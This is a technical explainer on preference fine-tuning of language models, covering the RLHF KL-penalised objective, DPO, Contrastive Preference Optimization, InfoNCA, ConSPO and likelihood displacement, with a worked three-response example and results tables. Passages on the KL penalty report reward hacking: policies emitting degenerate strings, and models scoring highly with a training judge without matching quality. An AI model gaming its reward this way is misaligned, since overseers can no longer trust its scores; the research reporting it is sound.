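# Contrastive preference optimisation and explicit reward-distance constraints in language model fine-tuning

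## The training objective that both approaches share

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt. Pre-training on large amounts of text sets these probabilities so that the model continues documents plausibly. Developers then use preference fine-tuning to shift the probabilities toward responses that people, or models standing in for people, judge to be better. Contrastive preference optimisation does this by raising the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Methods with explicit reward-distance constraints start from numerical scores and train the model to reduce the distance between those scores and quantities computed from its own probabilities.

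Both approaches derive from an older optimisation problem, used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of preference fine-tuning, though people often use the term for the whole area. Another part is a class of "direct alignment algorithms", which skip the separate reward model and take gradient steps on the preference data. In all of this work, the model being trained is called the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it assigns to response y given prompt x.

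### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better one. For the prompt "How many moons does Mars have?" the preferred response might be "Two, Phobos and Deimos" and the rejected response "Mars has one moon". The labels come from people or from models. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes datasets of both kinds. HH-RLHF holds 170,000 chats in which a human annotator marked the better of two replies from an AI assistant, while UltraFeedback uses judgements from GPT-4.

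In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking labellers to rate outputs from one to ten, but gave this up in favour of comparisons. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, scores drifted as labellers got used to the model's changing output, and careless workers could pass the quality filter when most ratings were 7 or 8. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

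A single comparison records an order and nothing about the size of the gap. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x,y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Disagreement between annotators is therefore something the model expects, which is just as well, since the labellers whom Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

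A single reward scale cannot represent circular preferences, in which a majority prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The formula also uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the choice probabilities. Comparisons can therefore determine a reward function only up to a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

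### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models with the standard pipeline, which starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is ordinary next-token training on better text, and bad answers can't be used in it as examples of what to avoid. A frozen copy of the resulting model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, for measuring how much later training changes the model.

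Next, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. They minimised −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, which fits the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the loss, so the researchers had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. Any such number is an explicit reward, whether it comes from a reward model, a program or a test.

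The last step was reinforcement learning. The policy generated a response to a new prompt, the reward model scored it, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Labellers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

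### The objective and its solution

In that last step the policy does not maximise reward alone. For each prompt, the objective is

maximise over π:  E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses y sampled from the policy, and the whole is then averaged over prompts. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

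The KL divergence term is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, taken over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference model.

The idea comes from control theory. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces it to work on "KL control" and credits Jaques and colleagues (2017) with first applying it to models of sequences. It is still the textbook form, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it along with the usual implementation. The KL divergence of a language model can't be computed exactly because the sum runs over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the difference in log-probability at each token of a sampled response. They usually add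 the reward model's score at the end of the response.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty to continue stories in a positive tone, and it earned its reward with strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The reward model had been trained only on normal prose, so its scores meant little for other text. In the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the training still held the policy close to natural language. The resulting model wrote sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, and its closeness to the reference model preserved only its fluency.

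Later evidence supports this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL weights from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge not used in training showed similar reward hacking (high scores from the training judge without matching quality) at every weight. The KL penalty is therefore best understood as a limit on how far the model moves from the reference model. It offers little protection when the reward is wrong about text that the reference model would readily write.

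The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and write J(π) for the quantity to maximise. Writing both terms as one sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) · (log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β).

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))).

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominators do not add up to one across responses. Call their sum Z(x):

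Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Dividing by it produces a proper probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, where the objective equals β log Z(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this proof in full, but the result is older. Ziegler and colleagues had already used it to check how close their training came to the best possible policy.

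The normalising constant Z(x), also called the partition function, is the same for all responses to one prompt but generally differs between prompts. The numerator is each response's reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior, the reward as evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same equivalence for agents that act over many steps.

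*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, under the formula, any response the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. The formula also describes the best of all possible distributions, whereas training works from samples and searches only the distributions that one neural network can represent. In the sentiment experiment of Ziegler and colleagues, a clear gap to the optimum remained after two million sampled continuations, though more training largely closed it.

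### Reading the formula backwards

So far the reward comes first and the policy follows. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reverse:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right can be computed from just two models and a response. For any policy π, optimal or not, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the policy's implicit reward for that response. It is positive if fine-tuning has made the response more probable and negative if fine-tuning has made it less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response.

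At the optimum, the implicit reward equals the explicit reward minus β log Z(x), a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by such a term predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. In each set of reward functions that differ only in this way, exactly one has Z(x) = 1 for every prompt, and that is the one a policy can express as its implicit reward.

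Z(x) is hard to estimate. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, rewrite it as the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference model, but a very rare response with a very high reward can dominate that average.

Here the methods part ways. One route is to subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another response to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is common to both and cancels:

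r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)).

Rafailov and colleagues substitute the right-hand side, which is a margin, for the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. This turns a reward-model loss into a loss on the policy, and the resulting method is called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Matrenok and colleagues instead keep an explicit numerical target for each response. They fit the implicit reward to r(x,y) − β log Z(x), so they have to supply a value for Z(x).

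*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a position in between. It distinguishes which response is better from how much better it is. Its method uses the size of that gap but still works with differences, so Z(x) cancels. Whether to keep Z(x) and whether to use the size of a reward gap are therefore separate decisions, though writers on the subject often treat them as one.

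### An example with three responses

Suppose the model can give only three responses to the question about Mars. Response A is "Mars has one moon", response B is "Two, Phobos and Deimos", and response C is "Mars is the fourth planet from the Sun". The reference model gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The training data contain comparisons in which B is preferred to A, and none that involve C. In a real model, C would stand for the vast number of responses that no annotator saw.

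The normalising constant is

Z = 0.4·exp(0) + 0.3·exp(1) + 0.3·exp(0) = 0.4 + 0.815 + 0.3 = 1.515.

Dividing each of the three terms by 1.515 gives the optimal policy, policy P, with probabilities 0.264, 0.538 and 0.198. The probability of B rises, and the probabilities of A and C fall by the same fraction because they have the same reward. A policy that always answered B would earn the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be 1.204, for a total of −0.204. The reference model itself scores 0.3. Policy P scores log 1.515, or 0.416, which is the highest possible score. The balance between reward and KL divergence depends on β. At β = 2 the optimal probability of B would be only 0.414, and at β = 0.5 it would be 0.760.

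A second policy, Q, has probabilities 0.026, 0.054 and 0.920. The table shows both policies, with implicit rewards calculated from the unrounded probabilities.

| Response | Reference probability | Explicit reward | Probability under P | Implicit reward under P | Probability under Q | Implicit reward under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0.400 | 0 | 0.264 | −0.42 | 0.026 | −2.72 |
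| B (preferred) | 0.300 | 1 | 0.538 | 0.58 | 0.054 | −1.72 |
| C (in no pair) | 0.300 | 0 | 0.198 | −0.42 | 0.920 | 1.12 |

Under P, each implicit reward is the explicit reward minus log Z, which is 0.416. Under Q, this holds for none of the three responses. Yet under both policies B is about twice as probable as A, and their implicit rewards differ by exactly 1, the same as the true difference in reward. The policies differ in how much probability they give to responses outside the pair. Policy Q answers the question about the moons of Mars with a remark about the planet's position 92% of the time. It scores −0.81 on the objective, far below the reference model it started from.

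## Contrastive losses on response probabilities

With the margin in place of the reward difference, the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability of an annotator's choice becomes

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(m), where

m = β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability,

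L_DPO = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Computing it takes the log-probabilities of two responses under two models, four numbers in all. The policy doesn't have to generate any text. Rafailov and colleagues recommend a dataset whose responses came from the reference model itself. If the responses in a public dataset came from a model they cannot get, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference model.

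### The gradient and what it leaves open

The derivative of log(1 + exp(−m)) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the reference model's probabilities do not change during training. The gradient is therefore

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, both with weight βσ(−m), where m is the margin. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero and σ(−m) is 0.5. This factor falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, but rises to 0.88 if the policy has moved the wrong way and the margin is −2. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly therefore get the most weight.

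Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting. The unweighted version minimises log π(y_l|x) − log π(y_w|x), which has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by pushing the rejected response's probability toward zero, and the push does not weaken as that probability falls. Even with the weighting, an upward push on the preferred response does not guarantee that its probability rises, because all responses share the same network parameters, and in practice it often falls.

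In the example with three responses, policies P and Q both have a margin of 1. Their loss on the pair is therefore log(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.313, compared with 0.693 for the reference model, and the weight in the gradient is 0.269 for both. More comparisons between A and B cannot distinguish the two policies, although P gives the correct answer ten times as often as Q.

The result of training depends on how a step on A and B affects C. Suppose the toy model stored one adjustable score per response and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum). The gradient would raise B's score, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. When the margin reached 1, the probabilities would be 0.234, 0.477 and 0.289. This distribution differs from both P and Q, but its value on the shared objective is 0.39, close to P's 0.416. A neural network doesn't adjust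 each response's score separately, so a step on A and B also changes C's score, by an amount that the loss doesn't control.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, which contains the reference model. This is true of the derivation, which starts from the KL-penalised objective, but it does not reliably describe what the loss enforces on a finite dataset, since the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.12 for P and 0.87 for Q.

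If every annotator prefers B, the loss falls toward zero as the margin goes to infinity, so no finite margin is best. A reward gap of 1 implies that 27% of comparisons favour A, and when the dataset includes these, the average loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1. Training therefore depends on disagreement between annotators to determine the size of the gap, but many datasets do not record this disagreement because they have only one label per pair.

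### Contrastive Preference Optimization

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, removed the reference model from the loss. They were working on machine translation and had two practical complaints about DPO: it needs memory for two models, and it has to run both. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, its two terms would cancel, leaving

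L_pair = −log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)).

(The initials CPO usually refer to this method, but a different method from 2026, Constrained Preference Optimization, has the same initials.)

Xu and colleagues justify the change with an upper bound. Suppose the reference model were an ideal policy π_w that always gave the preferred response. With a = π(y_w|x)^β, b = π(y_l|x)^β and c = π_w(y_l|x)^β, the DPO loss for this reference model is −log(ac/(ac + b)). Adding log c, which does not depend on π, gives log((ac + b)/a). Since c is at most 1, this is at most log((a + b)/a), which is L_pair. Minimising L_pair therefore minimises an upper bound on a DPO loss, up to a constant.

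The bound gives little support to the method. The ideal policy gives the preferred response probability 1 and every other response probability 0, so c is 0 and the constant log c is infinite. Only log(b/a) remains under the bound, and this is β times the unweighted difference that made models degenerate in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The ideal policy is also not the model from before training, so the bound implies nothing about staying close to that model. *InPars+* (2025), on synthetic data for search systems, nonetheless repeats the argument that the method approximates DPO by minimising an upper bound.

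The full loss has a second term:

L_CPO = L_pair − log π(y_w|x).

The term −log π(y_w|x) is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response y_w. Xu and colleagues derive it from a constraint that keeps the KL divergence from the distribution of preferred responses to the policy small. They add this constraint to the loss with a multiplier of 1, and the divergence reduces to −log π(y_w|x) because they treat the preferred response as having probability 1 in the data. The term keeps the policy close to the preferred responses, whereas the penalty in the shared objective keeps it close to the reference model.

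The likelihood term separates P from Q, which the pairwise term does not. With β at 1, L_pair is 0.40 for both, but the likelihood term is 0.62 for P and 2.92 for Q, because it depends on the probability of B itself and not only on its ratio to that of A. P does not minimise the full loss either. The loss reaches zero when the policy always answers B, which does worse on the shared objective than the reference model. The likelihood term keeps probability from shifting to C, but it also pulls the policy toward plain imitation.

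### The translation experiment

Supervised fine-tuning for translation treats human translations as correct, and Xu and colleagues first tested this assumption. In one of their examples, the official English version of a Chinese sentence about Haiti's electoral council reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", without spelling out the abbreviation. They scored 2,009 sentences for each translation direction with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two neural networks of about 10 billion parameters that grade translations without a human reference. For translation into English, the output of their own 13-billion-parameter model, ALMA-13B-LoRA, scored higher than the human version in 73% of cases with KIWI-XXL and 60% with XCOMET. For translation from English, the figures were 42% and 35%.

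They then built preference pairs from these sentences in ten translation directions, between English and each of German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Each source sentence had a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA. The translation with the highest average score from the two graders became the preferred response, the one with the lowest became the rejected response, and the third was discarded. They also added about 2,000 pairs judged by people, which made little difference, bringing the total to 22,000. They trained for one pass through the data with β at 0.1, updating only 12 million added parameters, 0.1% of the model's size.

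The table gives average scores on test sets from WMT, an annual translation competition. BLEU, an older measure, counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human translation.

| System | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET | From English: BLEU | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET | Into English: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winners | 84.81 | 93.78 | 38.98 | 81.19 | 87.13 | 43.55 |
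| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 33.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 | 37.09 |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA, the starting model | 82.66 | 92.76 | 31.87 | 81.50 | 86.74 | 35.82 |
| + supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | 82.42 | 92.54 | 30.90 | 81.99 | 88.40 | 36.53 |
| + DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 30.87 | 81.36 | 86.58 | 35.28 |
| + Contrastive Preference Optimization | 85.74 | 94.05 | 27.03 | 82.43 | 89.11 | 35.45 |

Contrastive Preference Optimization scored higher than the other two training methods on the neural graders in every case. It also beat GPT-4 and the competition winners when translating from English, but scored slightly below GPT-4 when translating into English. DPO made the model slightly worse.

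The same two graders had chosen the training pairs, however, so higher scores could simply mean that the model had learned their biases. Xu and colleagues tested this by having each grader choose the pairs alone. With pairs chosen by KIWI-XXL, the XCOMET score for translation from English still rose to 93.97, and with pairs chosen by XCOMET, the KIWI-XXL score rose to 85.43. But the two graders come from the same family of models and may share errors. The score from BLEURT, a neural metric outside that family, rose from 73.96 to 74.79 for translation into English. Xu and colleagues also argue that a grader's flaws can't be easy to exploit, since DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs failed to raise most of the scores for translation from English. This is weak evidence, because contrastive preference optimisation could still exploit those flaws by optimising more effectively than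 the other two methods.

BLEU fell by almost five points for translation from English. Xu and colleagues argue that BLEU gives low scores to good translations that use different words from the human translation, and that it is of little use for evaluating strong systems. They may be right, since COMET-22, a neural metric that also uses the human translation, rose by 0.74. But in the calibration they use to judge which score differences people would notice, a BLEU difference of 3.35 corresponds to 85% agreement with human judgement, and the fall was larger than that.

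The most direct evidence comes from four bilingual speakers, who rated 400 Chinese sentences translated into English by the model before and after training. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6. The trained model's translation was better in 37.5% of cases, worse in 22.2% and tied in the rest. This is a real improvement, but the speakers rated only translations from Chinese into English, and BLEU had fallen mainly in translations from English.

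The new loss differs from DPO in that it drops the reference model and adds a likelihood term, so the gap between them in the table does not show that dropping the reference model helps. Removing either the preference term or the likelihood term from the new loss lowered performance, and adding the likelihood term to DPO improved DPO significantly.

Xu and colleagues also tried replacing the rejected translation, originally the worst of three real ones, with a copy of the preferred translation in which they had deleted some words and swapped neighbouring ones. The KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13, probably because garbled text receives a small gradient weight. Without a reference model, the margin at the start of training is β times the difference between the two log-probabilities. A competent translation model already gives garbled text a very low probability,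 so the margin starts out large and the weight small, which leaves less to learn than good but imperfect translations do.

### Other functions of the margin

DPO passes the margin through a logistic function because the Bradley-Terry model contains one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat this as one choice among many. Predicting which of two responses an annotator prefers is a two-way classification problem, and statisticians have studied loss functions for that problem for decades. Any such function f that slopes downward at zero yields a preference loss f(m). Three of them correspond to methods already in use:

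| Function | Formula | Method | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | DPO | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | SLiC | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | (m − 1)² | IPO | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The logistic, hinge and squared losses differ in how they treat a large margin between the preferred and rejected responses. The logistic loss keeps increasing the margin, but with a gradient that shrinks as the margin grows. The hinge loss has no effect once the margin reaches 1, and the squared loss reduces any margin above 1, so IPO fits the margin to a target. If the data always rank three responses in the same order, the logistic loss drives the policy toward giving the top response every time, whatever the value of β. The hinge and squared losses prevent this. The original SLiC method and Contrastive Preference Optimization also add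 a supervised term.

Near the start of training, when margins are small, the smooth losses behave alike. With ρ for m/β, a Taylor expansion gives

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ².

Since f′(0) is negative, the linear term lowers the loss as the margin grows. The quadratic term penalises any departure of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities from its value under the reference model. The weight of the quadratic term relative to the linear term is β|f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is β/2 for the logistic loss (DPO) and β for the squared loss (IPO). DPO therefore needs about twice the β of IPO for equally strong regularisation toward the reference model.

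That pull differs from the KL penalty of the shared objective because the preference loss averages over responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence has the same squared form, but averaged over responses sampled from the current policy. In the toy example, the quadratic penalty is the same for P and Q, since ρ is 1 for both, although Q's KL divergence is seven times as large. No choice of f can fix this, because every loss in the family is a function of the margin.

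In a summarisation experiment, Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge and trained policies with six loss functions and a range of values for β. As policies moved away from the starting model, their win rates first rose and then fell. All six losses reached a similar peak at a similar KL divergence. The squared loss and its truncated variant performed best at a β of about 1, and the others mostly at around 10. The quadratic penalty tracked the KL divergence fairly well when β was large and poorly when it was small. A second evaluation, in which a PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries, also found that the losses performed roughly equally well. These results suggest that the choice of β matters more than the choice of loss function.

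### Several responses with scores

Many datasets contain more than two responses per prompt, each with a score from a strong model. To use them for DPO, developers usually pair the best response with a random other one and discard the remaining responses and all the scores. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) proposes a loss, InfoNCA, that uses all the responses and their scores.

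The derivation starts from a guessing game. Someone draws one response from the optimal policy π* and K − 1 responses from the reference model, then shuffles them. Given only the rewards, which one came from π*? Because π* is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/α), where α plays the part of β in the shared objective, the probability that it was response i is exp(r_i/α) divided by the sum of the same expression over all K responses. These probabilities serve as soft labels. The policy makes its own guess by applying a softmax to its implicit rewards r̂_i, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

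L_InfoNCA = −Σ_i [exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)] · log[exp(r̂_i) / Σ_j exp(r̂_j)].

With two responses and α close to zero, the better response gets all the weight and the formula becomes the DPO loss. When α is 1, the labels for A and B in the toy example are 0.269 and 0.731, which match how often Bradley-Terry annotators would choose each one. The loss then has its minimum at a margin of 1, even if the data doesn't record annotator disagreement, because the scores give the size of the gap.

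Adding the same constant to every implicit reward in the set leaves the InfoNCA loss unchanged, so with only A and B in the set, the loss is still 0.582 for both P and Q. Adding C, with its reward of 0, makes the loss 0.98 for P and 2.53 for Q. The set now contains every possible response, and because their probabilities must add to one, they cannot all rise or fall by the same factor. A real set of four responses leaves out nearly all possible responses, so the probabilities in it can still shift together. Chen and colleagues report that the likelihood of responses tends to fall during training, as it does with DPO, and they offer a related method, NCA, that scores each response separately.

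One experiment compared InfoNCA with DPO by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on data with four scored responses per prompt. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, InfoNCA scored 7.63 and DPO 7.34. On AlpacaEval, InfoNCA had a win rate of 92.35% and DPO 90.60%. Running DPO on all six possible pairs gave 7.38 and 90.29%, so the extra responses alone did not explain the gain. In direct comparisons, though, InfoNCA beat ordinary DPO 56.9% of the time, while DPO with three pairs per prompt beat it 58.1% of the time. On these figures, using the scores gives a modest advantage.

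### Contrasts among the policy's own responses

All the losses so far use a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is common for mathematics and programming, the policy generates several responses to each question and a program marks each one right or wrong. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (Beijing Institute of Technology, Alibaba and other institutions, May 2026) applies the contrastive approach to this setting.

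It begins with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for its group. With rewards of 0 and 1, and leaving aside the KL penalty, the GRPO objective for one question equals

√(p(1 − p)) × (average score of right responses − average score of wrong responses),

where p is the share of right responses. So GRPO is already contrastive. A response's score here is the average, over its tokens, of the ratio between the token's probability under the current policy and under the slightly older policy that wrote it, with a cap on how much a large change can count. The paper objects that these ratios measure recent change, so the gap can widen while a wrong response remains more probable than a right one. It also objects that all right responses in a group get the same weight, and so do all wrong ones.

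The proposed alternative, ConSPO, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, as the earlier offline method SimPO does. It then compares each right response with all the wrong ones in the group. If s⁺ is the score of a right response and the s⁻ are the scores of the wrong ones, the quantity to maximise is the average over right responses of

τ log[exp((s⁺ − M)/τ) / (exp((s⁺ − M)/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))].

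The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights respond to differences in score. M is a required lead that grows from 0 to its full value over the first 30% of training. If P⁺ is the fraction inside the logarithm, the upward push on a right response is proportional to 1 − P⁺, so it shrinks as the response's lead grows, just as σ(−m) does in DPO. The downward push is strongest on the most probable wrong responses.

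Sampling also includes responses that a fixed pair omits. Under policy Q, response C would make up 92% of the samples, the checking program would mark it wrong, and the loss would lower its probability. But this happens only when the group also contains a right response, because ConSPO discards groups that are all right or all wrong. With eight samples per question, Q would produce at least one B about 36% of the time.

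The experiments trained small open models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks, or four for the Llama 3B model.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best of the other methods tested | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
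| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.9 | 27.4 | 28.6 | 29.2 |

A 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.0 with ConSPO and 60.2 with GRPO. ConSPO consistently scored higher, which is some evidence in its favour. But the researchers tested each model every 100 steps and reported its best result, so the test problems also helped to choose the checkpoint. They also did not report how much scores varied between training runs.

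They also tested changes to individual parts of the method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Replacing the softmax comparison with GRPO's simple difference cut the average from 44.4 to 42.7, and going back to clipped ratios as scores cut it to 43.4. Removing the required lead gave 44.1, and fixing the lead from the start gave 43.9, but these last two differences are too small to support much of a conclusion.

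It is less clear that ConSPO works for the reason given. The experiments set the temperature τ to 10, so a wrong response whose every token is e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as the corresponding token of another gets only 10.5% more weight. Right responses in a group therefore receive nearly equal weights, much as they do under GRPO. However, ConSPO does change the weight of whole questions. If the scores in a group of eight are close together, the total upward weight is about 0.88 with one right response and 0.80 with four, compared with 0.33 and 0.50 under GRPO. ConSPO thus gives relatively more weight to questions that the policy rarely solves, and the test that removed the softmax comparison also removed this shift.

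## Why preferred responses can lose probability

A contrastive loss can fall while the preferred response loses probability, provided the rejected response loses it faster. Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO training often ends this way. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Policy Q in the three-response example is a catastrophic case because B's lost probability goes to the irrelevant response C.

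### Evidence for the fall

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tracked the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses in held-out pairs during DPO. Both fell when they trained Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the preferred response rose and that of the rejected response fell. They attribute the difference partly to the larger model's capacity and partly to the pairs, since UltraFeedback can pair a GPT-4 answer with a GPT-3.5 answer. The comparison can't separate these causes because both the model and the data changed. Tajwar and colleagues also studied a simplified problem with ten-symbol responses, in which they varied only the number of prompts. Training with the contrastive loss IPO raised the probability of preferred responses when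 there were few prompts and lowered it when there were many.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses. Despite the fall in probability under DPO, DPO produced a wider margin between the two on both datasets and a larger gain in the score from a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues tested an even simpler case. Each of their prompts contains a statement, and the model answers with a single token to indicate whether it agrees. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

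| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no"; variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
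| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, is harmless because the probability moved to other forms of "yes", which are separate tokens when they begin with a lower-case letter or a space. The second row is worse, since training the model to say "No" made "Yes" more likely. Displacement also occurred with IPO instead of DPO, and in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning. It therefore does not require long responses, many prompts or a supervised phase, though larger datasets and longer supervised training both seem to aggravate it.

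### Similar responses within a pair

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the network's last layer. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z also has a vector, W_z, and its score is the inner product of W_z and h. The gradient of log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) with respect to h is W_w − W_l. A training step therefore moves h in that direction, which changes the score of every token z in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩. If W_w and W_l are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point toward some third token. For "No" and "Never", the shared part presumably includes negation, which would explain why "Yes" gains probability.

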